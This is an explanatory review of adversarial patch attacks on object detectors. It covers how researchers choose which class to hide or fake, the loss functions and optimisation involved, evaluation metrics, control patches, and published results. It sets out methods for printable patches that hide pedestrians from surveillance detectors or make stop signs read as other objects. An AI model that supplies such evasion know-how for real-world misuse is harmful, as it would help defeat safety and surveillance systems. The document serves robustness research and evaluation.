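# Choosing the target class in adversarial patch attacks on object detectors

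## The object to hide and the label to produce

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class name such as "person" or "bus" and a confidence score. Surveillance systems and self-driving cars rely on detectors. An adversarial patch is a pattern that, when in view, can make a detector miss an object, give it the wrong name, or report one that is not there. An attacker, or a researcher testing the detector, optimises the patch's colours against the network and then prints the patch or pastes it into a digital image. Other adversarial attacks spread tiny changes over the whole image. Those changes rarely survive a printer and a camera (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023, *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*), so attacks in the physical world use a pattern that people can see.

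The "target class" that an attacker chooses for a patch can mean two different things. The *victim class* is the kind of real object that the patch should hide or make the detector mislabel. The *target label* is the class name that the detector should output. A class that works well as one may not work well as the other, because the two enter the attack at different points.

### From image to boxes

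Detectors start with far more boxes than they report. Ren, He and colleagues (2015) built the standard two-stage design in *Faster R-CNN*. Its first stage slides a small network over a grid of positions and tries nine template boxes at each one, in three sizes and three shapes. A 1000 × 600 pixel image has about 60 × 40 positions, which makes roughly 20,000 candidate boxes. For each candidate, the network outputs a correction to the box's position and size, plus an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object of any known class rather than background. This is easier than identifying the object's class (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). After pruning, the best few hundred candidates go to the second stage, which scores each one for every class.

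One-stage detectors do all of this in a single pass. The original YOLO, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and each cell predicts two boxes, 98 in total. Each box has a confidence value, which combines the probability that it contains an object with how well the box fits. Each cell also has class probabilities that assume an object is present. The detector multiplies a box's confidence by its cell's class probabilities to get class scores, so if a patch drives the confidence to zero, the box's scores for all classes also fall to zero.

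Newer YOLO models do not always have that shared factor. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dense output with 8,400 locations, each holding only one score per class and four numbers for the box. To hide a person from such an output, a patch has to lower the "person" score itself. This probably ties the patch more closely to its victim class than an attack on objectness does.

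Many candidate boxes cover the same object, so most detectors finish with non-maximum suppression (NMS). *AdROD* (2026), a paper on robust detection for driving, describes the usual procedure. NMS first drops every box whose score is below a threshold. It then keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. NMS measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

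Non-maximum suppression (NMS) makes objects hard to hide. Suppose three boxes cover one pedestrian, with scores of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.61, and the detection threshold is 0.5. Normally NMS keeps the first box and removes the other two as duplicates. If a patch lowers the first box's score to 0.10, NMS keeps the 0.88 box instead, and the pedestrian is still detected. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, put the real number of overlapping candidates at hundreds or thousands per object, and the patch has to suppress all of them at once. Relabelling runs into the same problem because many implementations apply NMS to each class separately, so a "stop sign" box can survive alongside the false "bus" box.

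Transformer detectors drop NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) proposed DETR, a model with a fixed number of slots, called object queries. Each slot outputs either a box with a class or "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one slot and teaches the remaining slots to output "no object", so DETR produces few duplicates. YOLO26 borrows this idea, and by default it outputs a list of at most 300 detections that needs no NMS. But Jocher and colleagues write that most detectors built on convolutional networks still depend on NMS.

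The evidence is mixed on whether objects are easier to hide from a detector that doesn't produce many duplicate boxes, such as DETR. *DisPatch* (2025) reports that DETR resisted three hiding attacks better than YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN did. But Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, made patches against 11 detectors, and a DETR-type model performed worst. Its accuracy on people fell to 4.56 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 46.37 for Faster R-CNN. The two studies used different attacks and different DETR variants, so the architecture alone does not predict how well a detector resists hiding attacks.

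### The patch objective

Making a patch is an optimisation problem. In nearly the form that Zheng and colleagues use, it reads:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathcal{A}(x,\delta,t)),\, y\big)\big] + \lambda\, L_{tv}(\delta)$$

- $\delta$ is the patch, a grid of pixel colours, and $\delta^*$ is the best one found.
- $x$ is an image from a collection $X$. For hiding and relabelling, every image in $X$ contains at least one member of the victim class.
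- $t$ is a random transformation from a distribution $T$: a rotation, a change of size, a change of brightness.
- $\mathcal{A}$ pastes the transformed patch into the image, and $f$ is the detector that processes the result.
- $y$ is the class whose score the attack acts on.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that gets smaller as the attack gets closer to its goal.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and transformations.
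- $L_{tv}$ penalises large jumps between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the patch smooth, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts.

The victim class affects the optimisation mainly through $X$ and $\mathcal{A}$. It determines which photographs the optimiser uses and which objects the patch is placed on, and therefore how much variation a single pattern must work across. The target label affects the optimisation only through $y$ and the loss. A hiding attack has no target label, and $y$ is the victim class, whose score the optimiser lowers.

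Averaging over $x$ produces a universal patch, one pattern for many images and many members of the class. The average over $t$ is called expectation over transformation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced it after earlier adversarial images had stopped working as soon as the camera angle changed. The method draws new random transformations at every optimisation step so that the pattern cannot depend on one view. Attacks differ in how they choose $T$. According to *AdROD*, one well-known attack on road signs draws the sign's size from a uniform distribution, while another takes its distribution from real traces.

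Wu and colleagues give a concrete case. They took 10,000 COCO images with people in them, pasted the patch onto every person the detector found, and minimised

$$\sum_i \max\{S_i + 1,\, 0\}^2$$

averaged over images and transformations. $S_i$ is the raw score of candidate box $i$, and a positive value means that an object is present. The sum runs over all candidates, which is how the requirement to beat every box gets into the mathematics. A box that already scores below −1 adds nothing, so the optimiser spends its effort on boxes that might still produce a detection.

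All of this requires gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the loss. To compute them, the attacker needs the detector's weights, which are available in the white-box setting but not in the black-box setting. One workaround in the black-box setting is to make the patch using a substitute detector and hope that it transfers to the detector under attack.

### Three goals in one street scene

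Picture a street corner with a pedestrian, a stop sign and a blank wall.

In a hiding attack, a pedestrian wears the patch on a coat and the detector draws no box around the pedestrian. The victim class is "person", and a paper may well call it the target class. The first printed patch against a person detector, in 2019, was a hiding attack.

In a relabelling attack, the patch might be a sticker on a stop sign that makes the detector label the sign "bus" while still drawing a box around it. The victim class is "stop sign" and the target label is "bus". "Target class" here normally means the target label.

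In a false-detection attack, which Zheng and colleagues call an "appearing attack", the patch makes the detector report an object that isn't there. For example, the detector may report a person where there is only a poster on a wall. The target label is then "person", and there is no victim class because no real object is being attacked.

So "target class: person" can describe an attack that makes a pedestrian vanish and also one that makes a pedestrian appear.

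Hiding an object and changing its label are not always separate goals. Nguyen and colleagues call an attack on a person detector targeted if the detector has to report one specific other class, and non-targeted if any result except "person" will do. A non-targeted attack can therefore remove the box or produce a wrong label that the attacker didn't choose. Wrong labels can be close to the true class or far from it. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) shows a printed patch that changed a YOLO model's top answer from "bicycle" (score 0.95) to "motorbike" (0.36), and a small digital patch that changed it from "boat" (0.91) to "cat" (0.92).

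### Datasets and average precision

Three collections of photographs supply most of the numbers in this field.

- **COCO** has about 123,000 images of everyday scenes, with an average of seven labelled objects in each.
- **Pascal VOC** comes from a yearly competition that Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, describe. Its 2007 edition has roughly 10,000 images and 20 classes.
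- **INRIA Person** is an older and smaller set of photographs for testing person detectors.

Person-hiding work still leans on the same material: *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tests on INRIA and COCO.

The usual score is average precision (AP), which researchers compute for one class at a time. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) sets out the steps. For the class "bus", researchers sort all the boxes that the detector labelled "bus" by confidence. A box is correct if it overlaps a real bus with an IoU above 0.5, but a second box on the same bus is an error. At each point in the sorted list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all real buses found so far. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean of AP over all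 classes. A stronger attack gives a lower value.

Pascal VOC 2007 has a quirk here that matters for reading older results. Its scoring does not measure the whole area. It reads the curve at 11 recall levels and averages:

$$AP = \frac{1}{11} \sum_{r \in \{0,\, 0.1,\, \dots,\, 1\}} p(r)$$

where $p(r)$ is the highest precision that the detector reaches at recall $r$ or beyond. Suppose the test set contains 200 buses and a patch hides all but one. The detector's most confident "bus" box is correct, and all its other "bus" boxes are wrong. Precision is then 1 at a recall of 0.005. The reading at $r = 0$ is therefore 1. Recall never gets to 0.1, so the other ten readings are 0, and AP comes out at 1/11, or 9.09%. The true area under the same curve, which is the measure for the 2012 edition of VOC, is 0.5%. COCO takes 101 readings, according to *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), and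 would give about 1% at a single IoU threshold.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested their patch on VOC 2007 in *DPATCH*. Average precision scores of 9.09 recur often in their results, as do scores of 4.55, which the formula gives when the best precision is one half. A single box can account for the whole difference between a class at 9.09 and a class at 0.00, so the higher score does not necessarily mean that the class was more resistant to the patch.

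### Success rates and control patches

AP averages over every confidence threshold, but a working camera system uses only one. Some studies therefore fix the threshold and report recall, the share of real objects the detector still finds. Others report an attack success rate, whose definition varies between papers. Wu and colleagues count a full success when the detector draws no box for the person wearing the pattern, a partial success when the box covers less than half of the person, and a failure otherwise. They also had to choose the thresholds themselves, which affects the result.

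AP and success rate can disagree. When Wu and colleagues photographed people in patterned clothing, AP showed a bigger effect than the success rate did. The detectors often still found the wearer but split the detection into several partial boxes, and the extra boxes count as errors in AP. AP also does not distinguish hiding from relabelling. The AP for "stop sign" falls whether the detector misses the sign or labels it a "bus". Measuring the success of a relabelling attack therefore requires counting how often the detector outputs the chosen label.

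A patch also covers part of the object, which by itself makes the object harder to detect. This effect can be measured with a control patch of the same size, in plain grey or random colours. The table gives Wu and colleagues' average precision (AP) results for people on COCO. They made the adversarial patch using YOLOv2. R50-FPN is a version of Faster R-CNN.

| Detector | No patch | Random patch | Grey patch | Adversarial patch |
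|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 10.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 18.1 |
| R50-FPN | 82.2 | 59.8 | 50.0 | 21.5 |

On R50-FPN, the adversarial patch lowers AP by 60.7 points, and an unoptimised grey rectangle lowers it by 32.2, so more than half of the attack's apparent effect could be plain obstruction. On YOLOv2, the grey patch accounts for 15.6 of the 52.9 points lost. These detectors are old and the exact values are outdated, but a drop in AP without a control is just as hard to interpret on a new detector. The choice of control also matters, since grey did more harm than random colours on all three detectors.

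Controls can also test whether the exact pattern matters or any busy texture would work. Wu and colleagues tried a crop from a Seurat painting that looks much like their best patch, and it did not consistently beat plain grey. A printed poster of their best patch also performed poorly when they held it upside down.

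## Hiding a class whose members look different

The first physical attacks on object detectors mostly used stop signs. A stop sign is flat, has one shape and one main colour, and usually stands beside a road, so a pattern that works on one sign has a fair chance of working on another. Even so, the early attempts had limited success. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) used five frames from each of 22 videos of approaches to stop signs to optimise three patterns. Two of them fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally when printed and stuck on a real sign. The third, which was much more extreme, did better.

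*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) sets out the difficulty: a pattern on a sign has to survive changes in scale, viewing angle, lighting and the position of the detector's box. Those are all changes in how a camera sees one object. With people, the object changes too. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, gave four reasons to expect people to be harder to hide than stop signs:

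- People differ in clothes, skin colour, size and pose, whereas a stop sign is always an octagon and usually red.
- People appear in many settings, and stop signs mostly at the side of a street.
- A person looks different from the front and from behind.
- A sign has an exact spot where the pattern can go, and a person has no consistent place for a patch.

### The argument as an optimisation problem

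Write $\ell(x, \delta)$ for the loss of patch $\delta$ on object $x$, already averaged over random transformations of size, angle and light. An attack on a stop sign comes close to having one object, $x_0$, and an attack on people has a whole distribution $X$:

$$\text{stop sign: } \min_{\delta}\, \ell(x_0, \delta) \qquad\qquad \text{people: } \min_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\big[\ell(x, \delta)\big]$$

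A single pattern for everyone cannot do better on average than a fresh pattern for each person. The cost of using only one is therefore

$$G = \min_{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(x, \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\min_{\delta}\, \ell(x, \delta)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

If all members of the class were identical, $G$ would be zero. The variability argument is that $G$ grows as the members differ more.

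Suppose there are only two people, and the loss is the detector's "person" score. Patch A lowers the score to 0.1 on the first person and 0.7 on the second, and patch B does the reverse. Patch C lowers it to 0.35 on both. Using A on the first person and B on the second would give an average of 0.1, so $G$ is 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25. But if the detection threshold is 0.5, patch C hides both people, so its success rate is no lower than with separate patches.

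$G$ depends on whether the same pixels lower the score on different members of the class, not on how varied those members look to a human. A detector has learned to give the same label to people in raincoats and people in swimwear, and it may respond to a patch similarly on both. Variety in appearance makes a large $G$ possible but doesn't guarantee it, so only experiments can show how large $G$ is.

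### How Thys and colleagues made their patch

The detector was YOLOv2, a one-stage model that predicts five candidate boxes in every cell of its output grid, each with an objectness score and a set of class scores. The patch started as random colours, and the procedure then repeated these steps:

1. Run YOLOv2 on photographs of people and keep the boxes it draws around them. This makes human annotations unnecessary.
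2. Rotate the current patch by up to 20 degrees either way, resize it, add noise, and change its brightness and contrast, all at random.
3. Paste the patch at a fixed position relative to each box, in the middle of the person.
4. Run the detector on the patched images and read off the highest remaining score.
5. Use the gradients to change the patch's pixels, leaving the detector's weights alone.

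Earlier stop-sign attacks transformed one picture of a sign many times. Thys and colleagues instead used real photographs of many people to account for variation in appearance, setting and facing direction. Because people have no fixed place for a patch, the team positioned it relative to each person's bounding box.

The loss that the optimiser minimised had three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}, \qquad L_{nps} = \sum_{p \in \delta}\, \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

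$L_{nps}$ is the non-printability score. It measures the distance from each pixel $p$ to the nearest colour in $C$, a set of printable colours, so the optimiser avoids colours that would change on paper. $L_{tv}$ is the smoothness term. $L_{obj}$ is the attack term, and the team tried three versions of it: the class score for "person", the objectness score, and the product of the two. They set the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trial.

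They tested the patches on INRIA Person with the same random transformations as in training, and included a random-noise patch as a control. To compare the patches as a surveillance operator might, they set a detection threshold of 0.4, derived from the precision-recall curve for unpatched images, and measured how many people the detector still found.

| Patch | Recall (%) | Points below the noise patch |
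|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | |
| Random noise | 87.14 | |
| Optimised to lower the "person" score | 77.58 | 9.56 |
| Optimised to lower the product of both scores | 39.31 | 47.83 |
| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.46 | 60.68 |

The best patch hid nearly three quarters of the people, and obstruction can explain only about 13 percentage points of that. The patch that attacked the class score was barely better than noise. The victim class, photographs and detector were the same in every row, yet the choice of loss changed recall by 51 points. Someone comparing two victim classes across papers that use different losses could easily mistake the effect of the loss for a difference between the classes.

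Most of the failures happened when the patch was off-centre on the person. The team also printed the patch at about 40 cm × 40 cm and filmed people holding it. The team reported that it generally worked and that its position mattered, but gave no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

### Objectness or class score

In YOLOv2, the class probabilities for a box add up to one, so when a patch lowers the "person" probability, the probability of some other class must rise. Since the objectness score is unchanged, the detector can still report the box with a different label. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) shows this with a car. Patches that lowered objectness removed every detection from the image, but patches that lowered the "car" score left a box around the car, which YOLO labelled "person", though nobody had chosen that as the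 target label.

Thys and colleagues saw this drift in the pattern of one patch, which they made by lowering the product of the two scores. It came to look like a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" class seemed to overpower "person". They had trained the detector on COCO, which has a teddy bear class. A detector with Pascal VOC's 20 classes has no such label for the box to drift to, so they expected patches of this kind to transfer less well to such detectors, though they didn't measure it. The objectness patch looked less like any particular class, even though they had placed it only on people during optimisation.

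Not all experiments rank the losses in the same order. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) tried to hide a green vase from YOLOv2 at five distances, under two lamps and with two patch positions, taking 500 frames in each condition. Their score is the drop in the share of frames with a detected vase, averaged over all conditions. Two patches that used the product of the scores got 0.536 and 0.424. The objectness patch got 0.135, worse than a plain white square at 0.241. The test covered only one vase and one objectness patch, so it hardly overturns the result on people, but it shows that objectness doesn't always have the advantage, even with the same detector. The detector often reported the product patches as a phone or a remote control, and the objectness patch as a wider range of things.

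Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, compared the three options for hiding snacks and fruit. The product of objectness and class score worked best in every case. Of the single scores, objectness worked better against YOLOv5 and the class score worked better against Faster R-CNN. They attribute this to Faster R-CNN's second stage, which classifies each region again after the first stage has judged whether it contains an object. Their class score is the highest score of any class, whereas Thys and colleagues use the score of the victim class alone, so the patch is still penalized if a box changes from "orange" to "apple" in Na, Lee and colleagues' version.

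That difference matters more now that many detectors, like YOLO26, have no objectness score to attack. Of the detector families tested in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024), only the oldest, YOLOv7, still had one. For YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR, the attack lowered the highest class score over all boxes, and for YOLOv10 it lowered the sum of the highest scores from the two output heads. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) takes the same approach with recent YOLO models. *TACO* (2024), which hides trucks from YOLOv8 with a painted texture, lowers the confidence of anything the detector reports over the truck's area, partly to avoid patterns that look like another class. Each class score in these newer models passes through its own sigmoid function, so the scores don't have to add up to one, and lowering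 "person" no longer forces another class up. The 2019 comparison between objectness and class score is therefore mostly outdated. But the class score did worse in it because a loss that covers only the victim class leaves the detector free to report any other label, and that still applies.

### Testing the variability argument

Thys and colleagues showed that one patch can hide many different people. They didn't show that variety among people made this harder, and several features of their experiment made it easier. They chose the INRIA dataset, where people vary less, because it mostly shows full-length pedestrians. They avoided COCO and Pascal VOC, where people vary too much for the patch to go in a consistent position; for example, a lone hand can be labeled "person".

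The clean recall is also 100% by construction, because the reference boxes came from YOLOv2 itself. Anyone the detector missed without a patch, perhaps because of an odd pose or poor light, was never counted, so the test excludes some of the most unusual people.

Nobody ran stop signs through the same procedure. The earlier sign attacks used different patterns and losses, and often different detectors. One of them covered the sign's entire red area, whereas a patch on a person leaves the face, hands and legs uncovered, as Wu and colleagues point out. Stop signs also vary somewhat in appearance. *ShapeShifter* (2018) shows examples from COCO that are in other languages, marked with graffiti or partly covered.

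Patches work even on the most varied collections, which suggests that variety is not a severe obstacle. Wu and colleagues trained their patch on the COCO people that Thys and colleagues had avoided, and it still lowered YOLOv2's AP far more than a grey patch did. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2019) reports an attack on WIDER FACE, whose 393,703 labelled faces differ widely in size, pose, expression, make-up and lighting. The patch covered a quarter of each face's box. On the easiest part of the test set, it cut recall from 73.4% to 2.7%, while an unoptimised noise patch of the same size left recall at 54.9%.

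The face patches also suggest why variety might matter less than expected. Yang and colleagues started from various images, including a lemon and a parachute, and each time the optimised patch came to look like a face and the detector classified it as one. Pasting on an ordinary photograph of a face was a far less effective attack. One reading is that the optimiser finds the features the detector uses to recognise all faces, and that these stay the same however much individual faces differ. However, faces are a favourable case because they all have the same layout, so the patch can go in the same place every time, which removes one of the four difficulties.

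Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, repeat the view that people are especially hard to hide because they look so varied. But they went further and tried to suppress objects of all COCO classes in YOLOv3's output with a single patch, even though these objects vary more than people do. The patch did not have to overlap any of them. A patch covering 5.78% of the image made an average of 73.5% of the objects in an image disappear, compared with the same image carrying a white patch.

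They had much more trouble with position. A patch trained at the centre of the image succeeded 95% of the time there, but shifting it by as little as one pixel cut the success rate to about 18%. Training with random positions raised the rate to 72.1%, and varying the position within each training batch added the last 1.4 points. Of the four difficulties that Thys and colleagues listed, the lack of a fixed position therefore has the strongest experimental support, and it is unrelated to how the members of a class look.

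*DePatch* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that damage to the patch also weakens the attack. In its retest of the 2019 person patch on INRIA, the intact patch reduced AP to 18.55, compared with 96.23 for a noise patch. AP was 32.87 with simulated rotation, noise and lighting changes, and 51.47 with part of the patch hidden, at an occlusion ratio of 0.1. The photographs showed the same people each time, so the attack weakened only because the patch changed, and a pattern on a stop sign is exposed to such changes too.

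Comparing datasets of the same class comes closest to varying variability while holding the victim class fixed. For *BadPatch* (2024), researchers made person patches by four methods and tested them on four sets of images. These are the attack success rates, in percent, for two of the methods:

| Method | INRIA | MPII | COCO | 1,000 collected web images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 56.8 | 60.3 | 54.5 | 67.2 |
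| BadPatch | 79.1 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 85.8 |

All four methods did worst on COCO, as the variability argument predicts. But all four did best on the collected images, which the researchers chose for their diverse scenes and high resolution. Image quality could explain this pattern just as well as variety.

### Other differences between classes

Victim classes usually differ in more than how varied they are, and the most important other difference is probably the share of the object that the patch covers. *DAP* (2023) reports stronger attacks on INRIA as the patch grew from 0.3 to 0.6 of the size of the person's box. *Area is all you need* (2023) reports that smaller patches worked less well and concludes that effectiveness depends mainly on total patch area. In the vase experiment, the patch stayed near the camera while the vase moved away, so the patch blocked more and more of the view of the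 vase. Under the halogen lamp, with patch and vase both centred, the white square hid the vase in no frames at five inches and in all 500 at ten.

*Breaking the Illusion* (2024) measured the detector's confidence in example objects under patches of different sizes, with a random-noise patch as a control.

| Patch size | Person | Plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 cm | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
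| 7 × 7 cm | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| 11 × 11 cm | 0 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.09 |

Rackets look much more alike than people do, yet a 7 cm patch nearly hid the person and had almost no effect on detection of the racket. These results come from individual objects, so they are weak evidence about whole classes. But they do show that patch size can change which class is easier to hide, since the plant was easier to hide than the racket at 7 cm and harder at 11 cm.

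A patch's position on the object also matters. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tested ten ready-made patches at closely spaced positions across 50,000 ImageNet images and found stable hot spots where the patches were most effective. It tested image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, so the hot spots may differ for detectors. If detectors have similar hot spots, a class whose hot spot is easy to cover would seem easy to hide for reasons unrelated to how much its members differ in appearance.

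An object's size in the image affects detection even without a patch. In the vase experiment, YOLOv2 missed the unpatched vase in all 500 frames when it stood closest to the camera under the LED lamp, but detected it once a white square covered part of it. A raw success rate would count misses like these as successes for the patch. *AdvScene* (2026) therefore reports the additional failure caused by the patch separately from the raw rate. It also sets the default patch at 20% of the target object, which keeps coverage the same across objects.

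How often a class appears in the training data could also matter. COCO contains many more people than stop signs, so a detector trained on it is trained on more examples of people who are partly blocked from view. That would make people harder to hide even if they all looked alike. None of the experiments described here varies the number of training examples.

Success rates also vary by chance. Pavlitskaya and colleagues repeated one training run ten times with different random seeds, and the rates differed by up to 3.75 points. A small gap between two classes could therefore be due to chance if there is only one patch for each.

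### The missing measurement

Physical tests usually involve far fewer people than digital tests. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, reviewed seven papers on wearable attacks against person detection and face recognition. Six had tested between one and ten people, often the researchers or their colleagues, and the number for the seventh, the 2019 person patch, is unknown. With samples like these, nobody could tell whether an attack works better on some people than on others. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) still used only three actors, aged 25 to 27 and between 175 and 178 cm tall. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) did find that the same adversarial texture varied in strength between kinds of garment.

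A direct test would hold the detector, loss, coverage and placement constant, measure how much each class varies in appearance, and check whether $G$ or the success rate changes with that variation. No published study through 2026 appears to have done this. Na and colleagues met some of these conditions by hiding two groups of goods, fruit and snack packets, with the same procedure. Fruit presumably varies more than factory-printed packets. The table gives the percentage of objects that disappeared with optimised patches that started out grey.

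| Detector | Goods | Noise patch | Optimised patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Snacks | 33.6 | 91.1 | 57.5 |
| YOLOv5 | Fruit | 39.4 | 95.1 | 55.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Snacks | 65.7 | 73.7 | 8.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | Fruit | 70.4 | 92.2 | 21.8 |

Fruit was about as easy to hide as snacks on YOLOv5 and easier on Faster R-CNN, contrary to the variability argument. But Na and colleagues trained separate detectors for the two groups and didn't measure how varied either group was. They also say that goods within each class have consistent colours and shapes, yet they found that a patch's effect depended on the object it was placed on. They suspect that the detector relies on fragile features that differ between classes, and leave the causes to future work.

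Research on image classifiers suggests the same thing, though it doesn't measure variety within a class either. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) relates robustness to the distance *between* classes. Greater distance generally went with greater robustness, with some exceptions that the paper couldn't explain. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) creates one faint, image-wide disturbance for each ImageNet class. On the network VGG-16, these disturbances changed the label for 46% of images on average, but the rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. On a second network, ResNet-18, each class's rate differed from its VGG-16 rate by only 11 percentage points on average. Some classes are evidently easier to attack than others for reasons common to both networks, and intraclass variability is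 one of several possible reasons.

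## Measured differences between classes that are hidden

Few studies have used one procedure to hide several classes of object. The most informative is by Wu and colleagues, who made a patch each for people, buses and horses, then tested these and a plain grey patch on all 20 classes of Pascal VOC. They saw similar trends on COCO.

### People, buses and horses

The table gives average precision (AP) for the three classes that had their own patch. The last column gives the mean of the results for all 20 classes.

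| Patch | People | Buses | Horses | Mean of 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| Plain grey | 35.8 | 26.9 | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| Made for people | 5.5 | 13.5 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Made for buses | 16.0 | 18.4 | 20.8 | 14.5 |
| Made for horses | 16.0 | 26.4 | 27.9 | 15.9 |

With no patch, the detector finds people, buses and horses about equally well. Without the grey row, all three attacks would look like successes: each class's own patch takes 77.8 points off people, 64.5 off buses and 56.6 off horses. But the grey patch takes off 47.5, 56.0 and 61.8 points just by being in the way. The optimised pattern adds only the difference:

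- People: 35.8 − 5.5 = 30.3 points
- Buses: 26.9 − 18.4 = 8.5 points
- Horses: 22.7 − 27.9 = −5.2 points

So the horse patch was worse at hiding horses than a grey rectangle.

The person patch hid buses better than the bus patch did, and both the person and bus patches hid horses better than the horse patch did. The person patch beat grey on all 20 classes and beat the other two patches on all but bottles. The horse patch did worse than grey on ten classes and the bus patch on seven.

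Classes also respond differently to being covered by the grey patch. It cut AP from 77.5 to 3.0 for aeroplanes and from 84.9 to 7.4 for dogs, but only from 75.4 to 61.8 for televisions, perhaps because a grey rectangle on a television looks like a switched-off screen. People had the second-highest AP under the grey patch. Ranking classes by raw AP loss would therefore mostly measure how much a rectangle disturbs each class.

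### What this does to the variability argument

People were the hardest of the three classes to hide with plain grey, but the easiest with every optimised patch, including those made for buses and horses. The results for optimised patches don't fit the idea that variety makes a class hard to hide, which would have made people the hardest.

That looks like a clear refutation, but the comparison isn't a fair one. Suppose the optimiser had found the best possible bus patch, $\delta^*_{\text{bus}}$. By definition, no other pattern could then have a lower average loss on buses:

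$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{bus}}\big[\ell(x, \delta^*_{\text{bus}})\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{bus}}\big[\ell(x, \delta)\big] \quad \text{for every } \delta$$

"Every $\delta$" includes the person patch and the grey patch. The person patch did better on buses than the bus patch, so the bus patch was probably some way from the best one. The horse patch did worse than a single flat colour, which the optimiser could have produced. However, the inequality applies to the loss on the training photographs, and Wu and colleagues measured AP on different photographs, so the optimiser may have found a pattern that worked in training but not on new images. The figures of 18.4 and 27.9 are therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker could hide buses and horses.

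A fairer comparison uses the best patch available for each class, which is the person patch for all three. AP is then 5.5 for people, 8.3 for horses and 13.5 for buses. People are still the easiest of the three to hide, but the gap between people and horses shrinks from 22.4 points to 2.8. Among all 20 classes, the same patch leaves 12 with a lower AP than people, from 0.1 for chairs to 3.8 for trains.

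One pattern hid most people despite the variety among them, and people were no harder to hide than buses or horses. Buses and horses may not vary less than people, though, since horses bend, turn and carry riders, and buses come in many colours. Wu and colleagues didn't measure variety in any class.

### Why the person patch hides other classes

Wu and colleagues suggest that the person patch works on almost every class because people appear alongside most of them. Their loss makes this plausible, because it sums the scores of all candidate boxes, including those far from the patch. On a two-stage detector, those scores measure general objectness, so if a training photograph shows a person on a sofa with a dog, lowering the scores for the sofa and the dog also reduces the loss. On a one-stage detector, the scores measure the strength of the "person" class, so the dog would contribute little.

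The bus and horse patches fit this explanation. Wu and colleagues made both on R50-C4, a two-stage version of Faster R-CNN. Each lowered AP for people to 16.0, which is 19.8 points below grey. Their margins over grey were much smaller on their own classes. Street scenes with buses usually contain pedestrians, and many horses have riders, so the optimiser probably had many people to suppress.

Appearing together explains the results for other classes less well. If it were the main cause, the person patch should improve most on grey for the things people are most often photographed with. Chairs fit this pattern, with AP falling from 9.8 under grey to 0.1 under the person patch. But the improvement was smallest for bicycles and motorbikes, which often have riders. The person patch reduced their AP by only 23% from its level under grey, compared with 92% for cows and 88% for sheep and boats.

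The number of training images is another possible cause. The person patch was trained on 10,000 photographs. Wu and colleagues don't give the number for buses or horses, but COCO has far fewer photographs of either. A patch fitted to a small set may exploit details of those images and fail on new ones, which would explain why the horse patch did worse than a grey one. A small dataset doesn't always make a patch fail, though. Wu and colleagues also trained a person patch on INRIA, a much smaller dataset than COCO, and the printed version had a high success rate against YOLOv2, the detector they had made it for.

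The patches may also come from different detectors. Wu and colleagues don't say which detector they used to make the person patch in this test, or which one they tested all the patches on. Person patches from different detectors differ greatly in strength, so some of the person patch's advantage could come from the detector used to make it rather than from its target class. The patch's shape could also matter. Wu and colleagues chose 250 × 150 pixels because a human trunk has similar proportions, but buses and horses are usually wider than they are tall.

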